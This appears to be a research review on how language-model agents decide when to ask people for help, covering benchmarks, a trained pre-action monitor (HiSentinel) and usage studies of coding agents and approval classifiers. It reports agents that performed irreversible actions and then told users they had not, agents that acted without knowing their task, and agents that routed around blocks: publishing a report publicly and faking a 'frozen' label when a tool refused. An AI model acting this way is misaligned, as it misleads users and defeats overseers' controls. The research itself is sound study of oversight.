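Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents (OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol). Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a maximum time. The instructions didn't state this limit, but the agent could extract the current quotes from a list and calculate the full cost of each before learning it. A search returned six documents, including drafts, outdated revisions and limits for other purchases, and the real limit was among them only if the search succeeded. A program played the manager and always gave the right answer.

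Each setting had ten sets of four purchases. The table gives the mean total cost.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | PCP without the price of sharing | Always ask, most urgent first | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Every period | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| One period in four | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
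| One period in four | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The price of sharing made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and the cost of searching was high. In that setting, a search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success, which was not worthwhile for any single agent. PCP made 3.6 searches per set anyway and needed 3.0 answers instead of 4.0. It saved 11.2% on average, but with a standard deviation of 27.2% across only ten sets, that could easily be due to chance. A simulation of 5,000 sets is more convincing, with an average saving of 9.4%.

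The agents made no mistakes in their extractions, calculations or choices, and they correctly judged all 367 sets of documents. But PCP and the other policies controlled when each agent searched, worked or asked. The case study shows that a central controller can schedule such agents well. It does not show whether a language model would choose the right moment to ask by itself.

### Wrong answers and unknown odds

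The model assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from a search or from the person. The agents' perfect record is weak evidence for this assumption, because the prompt told them exactly which documents counted, namely approved ones from the buyer for the same purchase and the current revision. In practice, documents rarely come with such a rule.

Even occasional errors could change the best policy. In the example where a successful search saves 3, suppose one in ten successful searches returns an outdated limit, and ordering from the wrong supplier loses 30. The expected loss per successful search is then also 3, so the agent should not search at all. Withdrawing the question would make the error worse, because the person's answer might have exposed it. If people tend to answer wrongly instead, perhaps because they are hurrying through a queue, the agent should search more.

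PCP must also know p, α and a in advance. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong values on 144 sets of four tasks. They halved p or raised it by half, reduced α by a quarter, and moved a up or down by 0.2. PCP's mean cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the worst case rose from 1.8% to 10.3%. PCP did worst when it underestimated how often the person was available. The version without the price of sharing then did better, at 0.53%, because PCP overestimated how long each question would delay the others.

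These results suggest that rough estimates are good enough on average. However, all the tasks in a set had the same p, so the test did not cover cases where the controller confuses a requirement that is in the records with one that is not. Such mistakes seem likely in practice, and they would send the wrong agent to search.

The penalties are also uncertain. In the benchmark and the case study, κ, the penalty for notifying the person, was 0.1, which was a tenth of the penalty for one period's delay in the case study. For someone who needs several minutes to get back to their own work, κ should probably be much higher, and agents should search longer before they ask. The model also treats each answer as useful for only one task, whereas Fleet-DAgger trains the shared learner on the help it receives. If an agent saved the answer about time zones in the records, the person would not have to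 answer the same question next week.

Finally, in the model, the person appears at random and answers one question per period. Wang and colleagues point out that people often check in for a while and answer several questions in one sitting. If a manager cleared the whole queue every morning, the order of the questions would hardly matter, but an agent that asked just after the manager left would wait a day for its answer.

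## Tests of whether and when language-model agents ask

In Wang and colleagues' purchasing study, a central controller decided when each agent should search, work or ask, but a coding agent usually has to decide for itself. Partway through a task, it must notice that it lacks information, recognize that no file or tool can supply it, and stop to ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this skill on 300 tasks whose instructions they deliberately left incomplete, unclear or inconsistent.

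### Hiding what the agent needs

Half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes a real codebase to fix a reported problem. The other half come from BIRD, in which an agent answers a question by writing a query in the database language SQL. Annotators edited the instructions, code or databases to give each task three to five blockers, 1,131 in total. There are three kinds:

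- **Missing information (42%).** A question about "quick pit stops" doesn't say how short a quick stop is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** "Countries in the Middle East" could mean several different lists.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A request for statistics on schools in northern California names schools in the south of the state.

An agent must not be able to get past a blocker by guessing, so the annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as retrying three times. The answer must not appear anywhere in the files, and learning the answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another.

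Each task then had to pass two automatic checks. For necessity, reference models with no way to ask had to pass the task at most 5% of the time. For sufficiency, at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time after receiving all the answers. The checks separate asking from coding ability, but they also select tasks on which models fail without help. The results therefore measure how well models ask when they have to, not how often an ordinary instruction would cause them to fail.

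Most blockers become apparent only during the work. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the database questions and a way to ask, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it could explore the databases. A gate that decided whether to ask after only reading the instructions would therefore miss most blockers. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instructions themselves.

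### The ask tool and Ask-F1

The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human. An open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, takes the place of a person and compares the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

This simulated person is stricter than most colleagues. It doesn't answer very broad questions, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers for only one. Llama also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels, it accepted 91% of the relevant questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. An agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers on the first try in about 69% of runs (0.91⁴), although it could rephrase a question that failed. In other ways the simulated person is easier to ask than a real one, because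 it replies at once and is never mistaken about what it wants.

HiL-Bench scores the questions with three numbers:

- recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- precision = relevant questions / all questions
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%.

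An agent can have a high Ask-F1 and still fail the task, because it needs every answer to succeed. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with four questions scores 89% but fails, while one that resolves all five with ten questions scores 67% and can succeed. Ask-F1 also counts questions without measuring how often they interrupt the person. Five questions sent in one message get the same Ask-F1 as five sent an hour apart, although by LazyDAgger's measure the single message would burden the person much less. The tool wouldn't answer a combined message in full anyway.

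### What the first models did

The researchers counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Four models' pass rates, averaged over both kinds of task, were 75–89% with full information but only 4–24% when the models had to judge when to ask. The table gives the results for each kind of task.

| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when deciding whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
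|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, coding | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
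| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

Another table in the paper lists GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database tasks as 55%, not 25%. The higher figure fits the other columns better, because the model asked roughly one question per task and resolved about 0.6 blockers, so more than half of its questions must have been relevant.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the agents' questions look worse than they were. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). Over three attempts, it succeeds at least once 38% of the time, which matches Claude's score on the database tasks. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, also its actual score. For GPT-5.4 Pro it gives less than 1%, far below the 17% it scored. That model probably asked well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

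OpenAI's GPT models rarely asked. Most of their errors came from acting confidently on a false belief. In one database task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column called "economic_resilience", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. Google's Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks. Without the ask tool, it often failed because it kept exploring and never ran the final query. With the tool, it usually ran that query, and most of its remaining tool errors were wrong queries.

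Claude explored longest and sometimes stated in its reasoning that a task was impossible, but then submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that it recognized it was stuck in 45% of one category of failure, but this was nine of only 20 database runs. A language model also sorted the failures into categories. Its classifications were almost identical on repeated runs, which shows consistency more than accuracy.

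All four models resolved fewer than 40% of the blockers in the coding tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that the models have so many common programming patterns available that they fill a gap with a familiar pattern without detecting the gap. They have fewer such patterns to use for a database question about an unfamiliar business rule.

### Later models

The paper's full ranking includes newer models that did better, with GPT-5.5 passing 29% of all tasks. Scores have since risen much further. The table shows part of the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page as of December 5, 2026. Scale Labs is the research arm of Scale AI, which built the benchmark.

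| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3% |

Most scores have margins of error of four to six points, so the top three models are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in this ranking and 24% in the paper. Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare models within the ranking than to compare its scores with the paper's. The best models in the ranking now pass about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 did. The paper's conclusion that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date.

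The remaining gap still seems to come mostly from how well the models ask questions. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the fully specified tasks in the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon passes 99.2%. Those tests used different software and tasks from HiL-Bench, so subtracting one score from the other would be misleading, but neither model is likely to fail four in ten HiL-Bench tasks because it can't program.

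Models that are better in general don't always ask better, either. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 65.7%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below its predecessor's 41.7%, although the margins of error overlap.

There are two reasons to treat the ranking with some caution. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so the developers of later models can study or train on them. The Muse models also come from a Meta laboratory led by Alexandr Wang, a co-founder and former chief executive of Scale AI, as VentureBeat reported when the first of them came out. That is no evidence of favouritism, and Claude and Grok score almost as high, but a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

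### The instructions around the model

A model's tendency to ask also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. The harness in the main HiL-Bench tests includes instructions saying that a knowledgeable person is available and that the model should ask when it can't find an answer in its environment. Commercial coding agents have their own instructions.

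In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these products. The agents rarely used their built-in question tools, partly because some harnesses discourage questions once the agent has finished planning. With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%.

The researchers then added a second question tool and much more forceful instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same wording and 15% at best. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the codebase. Its original instructions had let it skip a question whenever it believed the code contained the answer.

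These gains show that the model in Codex could already ask useful questions, but not that the new instructions would suit everyday work. Banning the agent from inferring answers from the code does no harm on HiL-Bench, because the annotators made sure the answers weren't there. In an ordinary project, the code often does contain the answer, so under the same ban the agent would ask many needless questions of a person who may be answering several agents.

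### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tried to train the skill directly. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The reward for one run was

R = 0.3 × (questions that hit a blocker) − 0.1 × (other questions) + (share of blockers found).

A repeated question about a resolved blocker counts as one that finds no blocker. In a task with four blockers, an agent that finds all of them with six questions earns a reward of 1.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 2. The reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task.

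With four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss is penalized 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker. This low threshold suits a model that starts out asking too little. Someone who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty to 0.55, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of both kinds. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all improved. Each copy also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though these gains were smaller. The paper plots the improvements but doesn't give the figures, and with 30 test tasks, each task counts for more than three percentage points.

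The model improved on a kind of task it had not trained on, and Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. But every task of either kind contains at least three blockers and the same simulated person, so the model could also have improved by simply learning that something is always missing. Testing the trained model on complete instructions would help to separate the two explanations.

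### When the answer arrives

HiL-Bench measures whether an agent asks, but not whether it asks soon enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when it arrives during a run. They turned off the agent's question tool and supplied the missing information at a set moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

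The experiment used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, each missing information about the goal, the input data, a constraint or the background context. In MCP-Atlas, agents call online tools in runs of 6 to 20 actions. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro again supplies coding tasks. Gulati and colleagues first counted how many actions each model needed with full instructions. They then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in just over 6,000 runs with up to four models.

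The table gives the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts, where a case is one model on one version of a task.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
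| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% learning it no longer helped. These runs are so short that 10% means after the first or second action. An agent that learns then that the user wants a CSV file produces one, while an agent that learns halfway through may already have built everything around another format.

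Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about input data stays useful until about halfway through a task, since an agent can often find the right table by looking around. The evidence is thin, because the success rate was 0.36 when agents received the information at the halfway mark and 0.33 when they never received it, a difference of about one case among 28. In their significance test, input information did not clearly help at any point. Information about goals and constraints did, but only up to 30% of the way through, and only in tasks where the missing information would otherwise cause failure.

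The results contradict another claim in the paper's abstract, that after the midpoint any kind of answer leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint supplied at 90% raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and a goal raised it from 0.46 to 0.71. The best support for the claim is the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for late input information on MCP-Atlas, which amounts to about two cases.

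The coding tasks may be more forgiving because an agent can go back and edit a file, whereas most MCP-Atlas tasks have one correct approach. In DAgger's bound, u measures this same property, the harm a mistake does when help arrives immediately afterwards. The coding results are also flat partly because some tasks took a single action with full information, so all five delivery times fell at the same moment.

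Late answers waste work even when they let the agent complete the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received information at the 10% point had already taken 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with 10.4 for agents that received it at the 90% point. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something about the code, so the counts are upper limits on the waste.

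In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models choose when to ask in 300 sessions of office work. They warned the models in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

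The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh when every session was missing information. It also says the questions about goals came far too late, but this relies on the results from MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks themselves, success was 0.12 without the goal and between 0.08 and 0.12 when the goal was supplied at any point during the run, so asking sooner might not have helped. Even with the goal in the instructions from the start, success was only 0.20.

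Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, more likely because of a general difference in how well the two models did office work than because of their questions. The researchers suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but the simulated user supplied the missing information in reply to any question, vague or precise, so the wording could hardly have mattered. HiL-Bench's simulated user can distort a test in the opposite direction, because it gives no information in reply to a vague question.

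### Pairs of tasks, only one of which is safe to finish

Every task in these tests has something missing, so an agent that treats every instruction as suspect can do well, although its precision may suffer. A fairer test would include tasks the agent can complete without asking.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records. An agent passes the pair only if it completes the first task and either asks for clarification or declines on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

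The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59% of the others. They were no better at holding back when the action would change something, such as sending a payment, than when they were only writing a report. They did worst on conflicting evidence, passing 28% of those pairs. Models released since the spring of 2026 might do better, as they have on HiL-Bench.

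Some agents acted before raising doubts. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, the agent carried out the critical action and then told the user it had not. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 on tasks that involved changing something. Because the closing message is poor evidence that an agent stopped in time, Liu and colleagues also checked the record of tool calls.

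When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. Overlooking the problem was not the main cause of failure. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. A better detector alone would not fix such cases, because the agent had the information but didn't act on it.

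Software generated all the tasks and their simulated surroundings. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. The benchmark also counts asking and refusing as equally correct, so it can't show whether an agent that stopped would have asked a useful question.

### Acting without a readable task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested an extreme case of missing information. They froze recorded runs partway through, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the model to reply with either its next action or a question for the user. The runs came from three text-based simulations: household chores, school science experiments and online shopping.

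GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, acted without asking about the task in 81% of its replies in the household simulation, 37% in the science simulation and 95% in the shop. It did so most often when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a safe after walking up to it with a phone in hand. In such household situations it acted without asking 99.7% of the time, compared with 29% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

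Some of these actions were reasonable. Looking around is useful whatever the goal, and continuing the earlier steps is a fair guess because they came from an agent that had been given its task. Buying something is harder to justify. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, assumed that the user wanted grey curtains because it had selected grey itself one step earlier, and clicked "buy now". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those replies it acknowledged that the requirements were missing.

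The researchers looked for a cause in training. Fine-tuning an agent on recorded demonstrations is behavioural cloning, and the demonstrated action can often be predicted from the current screen alone. If the recorded agent has just selected every option on a product page, its next click is probably "buy", whatever the user asked for. A model can therefore copy the demonstrations well without relying much on the task.

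Researchers fine-tuned seven open models and measured their attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input when it produces a word. Over 800 training steps, attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the latest observation rose. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, so the researchers also swapped in new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often as training continued. One model correctly restated its new task, to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

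Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded response, let L_real be the model's prediction loss when it sees the real task, and L_swap its loss when it sees a similar but different one. The ratio

ρ = L_swap / L_real

is high if the response fits the real task much better than the other. The method saves this ratio before training as ρ₀ and adds

0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

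to the loss. If the losses start at 3.0 and 2.0, ρ₀ is 1.5. If they fall to 0.44 and 0.40, the model has become better at predicting the response, but ρ is only 1.1, so it now depends less on the task. The penalty is then about 0.09.

On unfamiliar kinds of task, the method raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for one model and by 3 to 6 percentage points for two others. It also made the first model less likely to repeat a recorded action after the task changed. These tests measured whether agents followed a task they could read, so they don't show whether the same training would make an agent ask when it can't read the task.

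## When coding agents pause, under a trained monitor and in everyday use

Many of the agents that failed to stop in AgentAbstain had already read the warning sign when they went ahead. One remedy is to give the decision to a separate monitor. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, train a small language model called HiSentinel to check each action that a coding agent proposes before it runs. The monitor reads the task, the history of the run and the proposed action, then chooses one of three responses:

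- **Allow.** The action runs unchanged.
- **Redirect.** The monitor blocks the action and explains the problem, and the agent proposes something else.
- **Hard pause.** The monitor suspends the run and puts a question to a person.

Only the hard pause hands over control. In one redirect, an agent had to stop the documentation tool Sphinx from warning that pages were missing when an extension had generated them. Its edit added a branch that did nothing, so the warning would still have appeared. HiSentinel blocked the edit, and the agent then moved the check to the right place and passed the tests.

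### Why check before the action runs

The HiSentinel paper justifies early checks with a finding from another team's paper, *Failure as a Process* (2026). The finding concerns 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Zhao, Li and colleagues collected runs by seven models in three harnesses. For each failed run, a language model drafted labels, and two people then settled on three moments: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure.

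In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half of the failed runs were unrecoverable by about step 12, and the median first sign of failure came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23.

Steps 7 and 12 are medians across all runs. Within a single run, the median gap between the two points was one step, so a person would often have fewer than five steps in which to help. In 39% of runs there was no gap, so a check after the action would have come too late. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover, and a person might still have rescued some of these runs.

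The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the first part of a run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. Telling the model the task's requirements raised the share of unrecoverable runs it caught from 18% to 29%.

About 58% of the decisive errors came from misusing information the agent already had, such as acting on an unchecked assumption or forgetting a stated requirement. Asking a person to fix those would take more of their time than having the monitor redirect the agent, which is a good reason to give the monitor that option. The monitor also shouldn't intervene on every error, since 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one.

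The models in the study date from 2025, and none of the 21 combinations of model and harness passed more than 45% of the tasks. Current models may go wrong later or in other ways. When the annotators picked out each run's decisive error, they already knew the run had failed, which probably made the error look more obvious than it was at the time.

### A teacher that knows how the run ended

The best evidence about an action is what happens after it, which a monitor can't know in advance. SafeDAgger's classifier faced a similar problem and learned from recordings in which the demonstrator's action was available. HiSentinel learns from recordings in which the outcome is available, using two models:

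- **The teacher**, with 30 billion parameters, reads the history, the proposed action, the rest of the recorded run and its result.
- **The student**, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, reads only the task, the history and the proposed action. It is the model that later serves as the monitor.

The student learns from a label on each decision and from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher chooses only between "allow" and "intervene", because recorded pauses are scarce. The method therefore adds the student's probabilities for redirecting and pausing, and compares the total with the teacher's probability for intervening. For example, if the student gives 0.5 to allowing, 0.3 to redirecting and 0.2 to pausing, and the teacher gives 0.9 to intervening, training pushes the student's total for intervening from 0.5 towards 0.9. The student learns from the label whether to redirect or pause.

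A filter blocks the teacher's advice when knowledge of the future did not help. The advice passes only if the teacher, knowing the future, picks the correct label and gives it a higher probability than it does without that knowledge. If the teacher's probability for the correct label is 0.9 with the future and 0.6 without it, the student learns from the teacher. If the figures are 0.90 and 0.95, the student learns from the label alone. The training loss, averaged over the decisions, is

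L = L_label + λ m τ² KL(teacher ‖ student),

where L_label penalises wrong labels and m is 1 if the advice passes the filter and 0 otherwise. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, τ is a temperature that smooths both sets, and λ sets the weight of the advice.

### Labels made in hindsight

The data consist of 6,923 decisions from recorded coding runs, 5,680 for training and 1,243 for testing. Following guidelines written by people, GPT-5.5 labelled each decision by whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to finish the task. It had access to what happened next in the run.

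Human auditors then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570 (25.3%), often because the agent was already fixing the problem or the pause came before the agent needed the information. The audit concentrated on proposed interventions, so it could remove false alarms but was much less likely to find needed interventions that GPT-5.5 had missed.

Many of the pause examples come from real sessions in which a coding agent asked its user a question. Zhao and colleagues removed the question and the answer, so the student had to recognise from the earlier part of the session that a question was needed. HiSentinel therefore mostly learns to pause where another agent asked. It probably has few examples of an agent that should have asked but didn't, which is the failure HiL-Bench measures.

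The labels are also judgements, not measured effects, because each recorded run continued in only one way. Measuring an intervention's effect would require restarting the agent many times from the same point, with and without the intervention.

On the test decisions, the larger student had an average F1 score of 81.8 across the three responses. F1 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. The same small models scored at most 30.2 when prompted without this training. The trained monitor scored 92.9 on pauses but 66.3 on redirects. Pauses may have been easier partly because so many came from one source with its own style.

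The monitor was much weaker on RootSE, a separate collection of failed coding runs. It picked the exact step of the decisive error in 9.8% of them and came within one step in 15.7%. That was better than most other methods using the same small model.

### What the monitor changed

The developers then used HiSentinel to supervise three coding agents on 50 ordinary tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini and 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which hides details the agent needs. A language model playing the user had the full instructions but answered only the question asked. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the larger monitor.

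| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini, alone | With HiSentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The largest gains were 14 and 10 percentage points, both for Qwen3-Coder. Claude, the strongest agent, solved three more tasks on each benchmark, and its runs used 58% and 74% more tokens.

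Another of the developers' tests suggests how much luck affects these figures. With HiSentinel, Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of the 50 ordinary tasks instead of 15. The developers then tried a way of reusing earlier computation that should have left the monitor's choices unchanged. It flipped 13 of 896 matched decisions, and the agent solved only 18 tasks, losing more than half of the gain. All three agents improved on both benchmarks, which is better evidence for the monitor than any single figure.

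In the run with 22 successes, HiSentinel intervened 242 times, or about five times per task. Zhao and colleagues judged 45% of these interventions helpful, 44% neutral and 11% harmful. That rate may be acceptable when software receives the corrections, but answering five questions per task would be a heavy burden for a person. The benchmark results combine pauses and redirects, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from asking.

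A version trained without the teacher solved only 34% of the ordinary tasks. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more needed interventions. The developers point out that an agent can sometimes recognise a needless correction and carry on, whereas a missed error goes uncorrected. That argument for intervening freely is weaker for hard pauses, because a needless question still interrupts someone.

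### How often agents ask in everyday use

HiL-Bench's asking rates come from tasks in which something is always missing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, each running from the user's message to the end of the agent's response. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

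By contrast, Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The study analyzed 500,000 Claude Code sessions for this question. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the asking rate they found was so much lower.

Part of the gap may come from what each study counts as a question. SWE-chat's example is a call to Claude Code's built-in question tool, so its count may miss questions Claude wrote as ordinary text. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, which included offering a choice between approaches (35%), collecting test results (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). The users also differ. SWE-chat covers volunteers working on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

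Both studies found that how often agents ask depends on the task. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

Neither study shows that the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, although a small language model assigned those labels. Some of these corrections might have been prevented if the agent had asked a question earlier, but others concerned plain mistakes.

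### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users give it more freedom than new users do, and also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

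Asking users to approve each action seems to be a poor safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests to run a single action. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

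Anthropic used these results to justify a new default for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Real developers may be more careful, but they also see many requests in a row.

People pay closer attention to plans, which they can judge before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent moved from planning to carrying out its plan, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls.

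Watching closely enough to interrupt also gets harder as people delegate more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual users of OpenAI's Codex gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. More than one user in ten ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Within OpenAI, an employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work running per day, more than anyone could follow as closely as HG-DAgger's demonstrator watches the car.

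Some products therefore let a classifier decide which actions need attention. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar mode, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

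### When the agent finds another way

Letting a blocked agent look for another route saves interruptions, but the other route may be worse. Anthropic's account of auto mode describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do, though the failed upload was already a natural place for Claude to stop and ask.

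IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a similar case in AFS, a system for running long scientific projects with agents. One agent had to freeze a manuscript so that nobody could alter it. When the freezing tool rejected the request, the agent saved the file again with a label that marked it as frozen.

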